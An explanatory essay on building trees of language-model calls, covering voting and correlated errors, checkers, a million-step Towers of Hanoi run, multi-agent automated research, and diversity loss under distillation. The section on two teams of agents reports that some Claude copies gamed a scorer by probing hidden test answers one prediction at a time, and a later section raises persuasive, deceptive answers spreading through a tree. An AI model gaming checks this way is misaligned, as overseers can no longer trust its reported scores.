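How much voting can improve this depends on what kind of errors make up the 5%. Assume that every call gives the same wrong answer on some subquestions, and that on the rest each call has the same small chance of a random error. Voting can remove the random errors but not the shared ones. If shared errors make up 4.5 of the 5 percentage points, unlimited voting at each node raises the tree's accuracy only to 0.955¹⁰, or about 63%. If they make up 1 point, the limit is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

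| Shared error at each node | Two calls are both wrong | Tree, one call per node | Tree, three votes per node | Tree, unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 4.5% | 60% | 63% | 63% |
| 1 point | 1.2% | 60% | 86% | 90% |

A builder who makes one call per test question can't distinguish the two rows. With two calls on each of 1,000 questions, the first model would fail twice on about 45 of them and the second on about 12. Independent errors would produce two or three double failures. The error correlations are about 0.9 and 0.2, so the first model resembles the typical small model in the Fermi study.

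The example also assumes that the parent splits the question and combines the subanswers correctly. If the parent has its own 5% of shared error, the 90% limit drops to about 86%. The example further assumes that the ten nodes fail independently. If shared errors tended to occur on all ten subquestions at once, the first model's limit could be as high as 95.5%, and if they never occurred on two in the same tree, it would be 55%. Real models also get some subquestions wrong in, say, 60% of calls, and voting makes errors on those subquestions more likely.

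For the first model, extra votes mostly waste money. The builder would do better to look for a model with less shared error or to divide the question differently. Needing five subanswers instead of ten would raise the limit from 63% to 79%, provided the larger pieces were no harder.

### When a checker is available

If software can reliably recognise a right answer, a node needs only one of its calls to be right, rather than a majority, so it can solve some subquestions that a vote gets wrong. Suppose the 4.5% of subquestions that the first model loses consist of 1.5% that it never gets right and 3% that it gets right in one call out of ten. A vote fails on all of them. With forty calls and a checker at each node, the tree would be right about 86% of the time instead of 63%.

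The remaining failures are also easier to handle, because when no answer passes, the tree can report that and send the subquestion to a person. A wrong majority can't be caught this way, since it looks the same as a right one.

A checker also makes it worth using prompts that would be too inaccurate to include in a vote. A prompt that succeeds only 5% of the time can still help if it solves problems that the standard prompt never solves.

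This depends on a reliable checker. If the checker passes one wrong answer in ten, and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of forty wrong answers 98.5% of the time. A second call to the same model is a particularly risky checker because it may accept the mistakes that the first call tends to make. A builder can test for this by giving the checker wrong answers that the model produced.

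### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar procedure to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate set of calls handled each move and received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move.

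At each step they sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same answer, the right answer wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.95 and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 6,900 steps. With p = 0.4 and the same lead, the right answer wins only 23% of the time.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on each of 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it got no step wrong both times. This was encouraging but weak evidence for a task a hundred times longer. If the true rate were 3 double failures in 10,000 steps, the test would still find none about 5% of the time, and the full puzzle would have about 300. The full run completed every move correctly, though a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed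 18 rounds of voting.

Replies longer than about 700 tokens (pieces of text) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When Meyerson and colleagues discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, fewer steps got wrong answers in both of the first two votes. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes for tasks where errors are more correlated, but did not need to here.

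The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the strategy was known in advance and all the steps were alike. A tree that evaluates plans must also work out a strategy, and its nodes may be far more likely to make the same errors.

### How two teams of agents divided their work

Two research projects from 2026 show how much copies of one model vary when they search for ideas that a computer can score. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

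Each copy worked separately but could read the others' findings in a shared forum. Each also started with a different, deliberately vague direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that one copy was assigned to try tools for examining a model's internal activity, and another to change how much weight each training example received. Copies without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training. They progressed more slowly and had a lower final score than the copies with directions, but still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

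Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and extra sampling, checking and debate reduced the imbalance without removing it. Asking one call for a range of views, as advised earlier, may therefore not be enough, because even a long list can concentrate on one approach.

The second project found less benefit from assigned directions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. Each team shared a forum, a ranking of results and a survey of the literature. Most teams settled on one kind of method. For sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own better answers.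 For power seeking, 95% trained the model on preferences between replies.

Starting the five copies from different ideas written by human researchers did not improve the results. A team's score also kept rising while the variety of its ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then tried to increase variety by rejecting any proposal that a model judged insufficiently new. The winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Scores on the target tests were as good as before or better. In a separate test using long conversations, the new method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

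The projects' results may differ because the first gave vague directions and the second gave specific ideas. The problem may also matter, since searching elsewhere gains little if the approach that every copy prefers already works well. Chance could also have played a part, because each project tested assigned variety on only a small scale. In both projects, however, copies of one model converged when left alone, so a builder who wants a wide search has to arrange for it and check that it helps.

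The first project also shows how copies can exploit a checker. Some copies worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues detected such tricks and disqualified the results, but they had not predicted any of the tricks.

### Answers that do not fit together

The subanswers in a tree have to fit together, which is harder when nodes have different personas. Suppose a county wants to know what a new tax would cost its small businesses. One node, with an accountant's persona, counts the firms with fewer than 50 employees. Another, with a tax lawyer's persona, calculates the average bill for firms with sales under a million dollars. Both answers may be correct, but they define "small business" differently, so multiplying them does not give the total cost to either group.

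The problem can arise without persona prompts, since separate calls may behave like slightly different people. If 90% of calls use one definition and 10% use another, ten calls will all use the same one only about 35% of the time. A builder may mistake the resulting disagreement for random noise in the calls and try to average it away.

The simplest remedy is for the parent to write the definitions, units and assumptions into every subquestion. Ought suggests two mechanisms that could help. A worker who is unsure which unit to use could look at the questions higher up the tree. The system could also store each answer and reuse it whenever the same question comes up. Ought proposes this to save work, but it would also keep definitions the same throughout the tree.

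Consistency is risky because a bad definition affects every node. If the parent wrongly specifies grams, later calls are unlikely to switch to moles. Storing answers can also spread one call's random error through the whole tree, so important answers need a vote before the system stores them.

A builder can get some of the benefits of both variety and consistency by using variety early. Many calls propose definitions of the problem, the parent call chooses one, and every later call uses it. If two definitions seem about equally good, the parent can run the tree under each and report both results, which takes about twice the compute.

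### Whose judgement the tree relies on

Christiano limited his hopes for HCH to cases where the person being copied is "suitably prudent and wise". He also thought that a more guarded person makes the tree less capable but more likely to serve that person's interests.

A mixture of authors offers no such assurance. It includes careful doctors, but also cranks, salesmen and people who enjoy misleading others, and nobody selected them for good judgement. If 1% of calls produce an untrustworthy character, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred calls will.

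A majority vote will usually discard that character's answer. The danger is greater when a parent reads every reply to look for unusual ideas, because a single persuasive but false argument may mislead it. In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it raised the extreme case, where an answer could persuade whoever reads it to give the same answer, and so spread through the tree.

Using one persona at every node restores some of the trust, because the builder can test that persona on thousands of questions and examine how it handles temptation, deception and doubt. But every node then shares the persona's mistakes. A mix of personas has some protection against deception, since a suspicious accountant may reject a claim that a trusting generalist accepts.

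The builder can also give the varied calls less authority. One well-tested persona splits the question, chooses the definitions and writes the final answer, while calls with other personas only suggest ideas and raise objections. The trusted persona accepts only suggestions whose reasons it can check. This works for the question about moles, which is easy to assess once someone has asked it. It works poorly for knowledge that nobody can put into words, such as a bilingual speaker's sense that a translation is wrong. The trusted persona must then either ignore that knowledge or accept it without checking.

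### Training the model on the tree's answers

Running a large tree for every question takes a lot of computation, so a builder may train the model to give the tree's answers in a single call. Researchers call this step distillation. The builder runs the tree on many questions, records its answers, and adjusts the model's weights until the model reproduces those answers. The new model can then fill every node of another tree, whose answers are used for the next round of training.

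*Recursive Language Models* describes a small example in which researchers recorded a 480-billion-parameter model delegating subquestions, filtered the records, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. The smaller model became better and more efficient at running a tree of model calls. The records needed care because 16% of the turns misused the final-answer command, and a model trained on such turns could learn the same mistake.

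If the nodes use majority votes, distillation has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Training fully on one round of votes multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. If the majority answer stays the same, further rounds push its probability towards 100%, whether or not it is right.

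The earlier example of dissolving salt and sugar shows what a tree could lose. Suppose in 5% of calls the model asks whether to count in moles, and each round of training quadruples the odds of the usual answer, which is in grams.

| Rounds of training | Calls that ask about moles | At least one of 100 calls asks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 8% |

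The calculation applies to votes on a whole question. A tree that splits a question into parts may reach an answer that few single calls would have given, and distillation can then teach the model something new. In a real tree, this effect and the effect of voting may occur together.

### Measured losses over repeated training

He and colleagues tested majority rewards by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it did at least as well as a model trained with the correct answers. Later, its answers increasingly agreed with one another while its accuracy fell. Changing the settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 training steps.

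Over 600 steps, training caused collapse with sets of 512 or more problems, but not with sets of 32 or 128. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this to the weights that all the problems share. Training pushes each problem towards its own majority answer, but it also strengthens any change that moves every answer in the same direction. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, while the common drift continues at the same speed and can eventually lead the model to give the same answer to every problem.

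Ding tested this in a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. If the same thing happened to a distilled tree, mistakes would begin to match across different subquestions as well as across calls to the same one, and we could no longer assume that ten nodes fail independently.

Rewarding only answers that pass a checker avoids reinforcing popular mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily preserve variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains that many different models can earn the highest possible reward when every right answer counts the same. One might repeat a single solution while another uses fifty. The paper describes an ideal target that removes the base model's wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions, but ordinary training can end up far from that target.

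Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with known answers. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training set, its accuracy with one attempt on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its coverage with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The extra training therefore made the model worse for a node with a checker and hardly better for a node that votes.

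They attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success, so more practice on that problem can't improve coverage but can still make the model favour fewer solutions. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, coverage on difficult tests rose above that of the base model. So the loss of variety depends partly on which questions the builder uses for training.

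Results from training on debates are mixed. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) reports that improvement often levels off when one model trains repeatedly on answers chosen by a vote after debate. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found modest gains beyond the first round, with the second or third round giving the best result in 23 of 24 comparisons. If all three rounds were equally good, we would expect about 16 by chance. One model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 82.8% to 85.6%, but another's rose from 72.0% to 74.6% and then fell to 70.8%. These scores measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether unusual answers were disappearing.

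A builder who distils a tree should therefore repeat step 2 after every round and measure coverage as well as accuracy. If coverage falls while accuracy stays level, the builder should stop or change the training questions. The earlier model may still be better for nodes that search or list considerations, so the builder should keep its weights. A new prompt format is unlikely to restore all the lost variety, because *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* traced the loss to the weights rather than to the format of the written reasoning.
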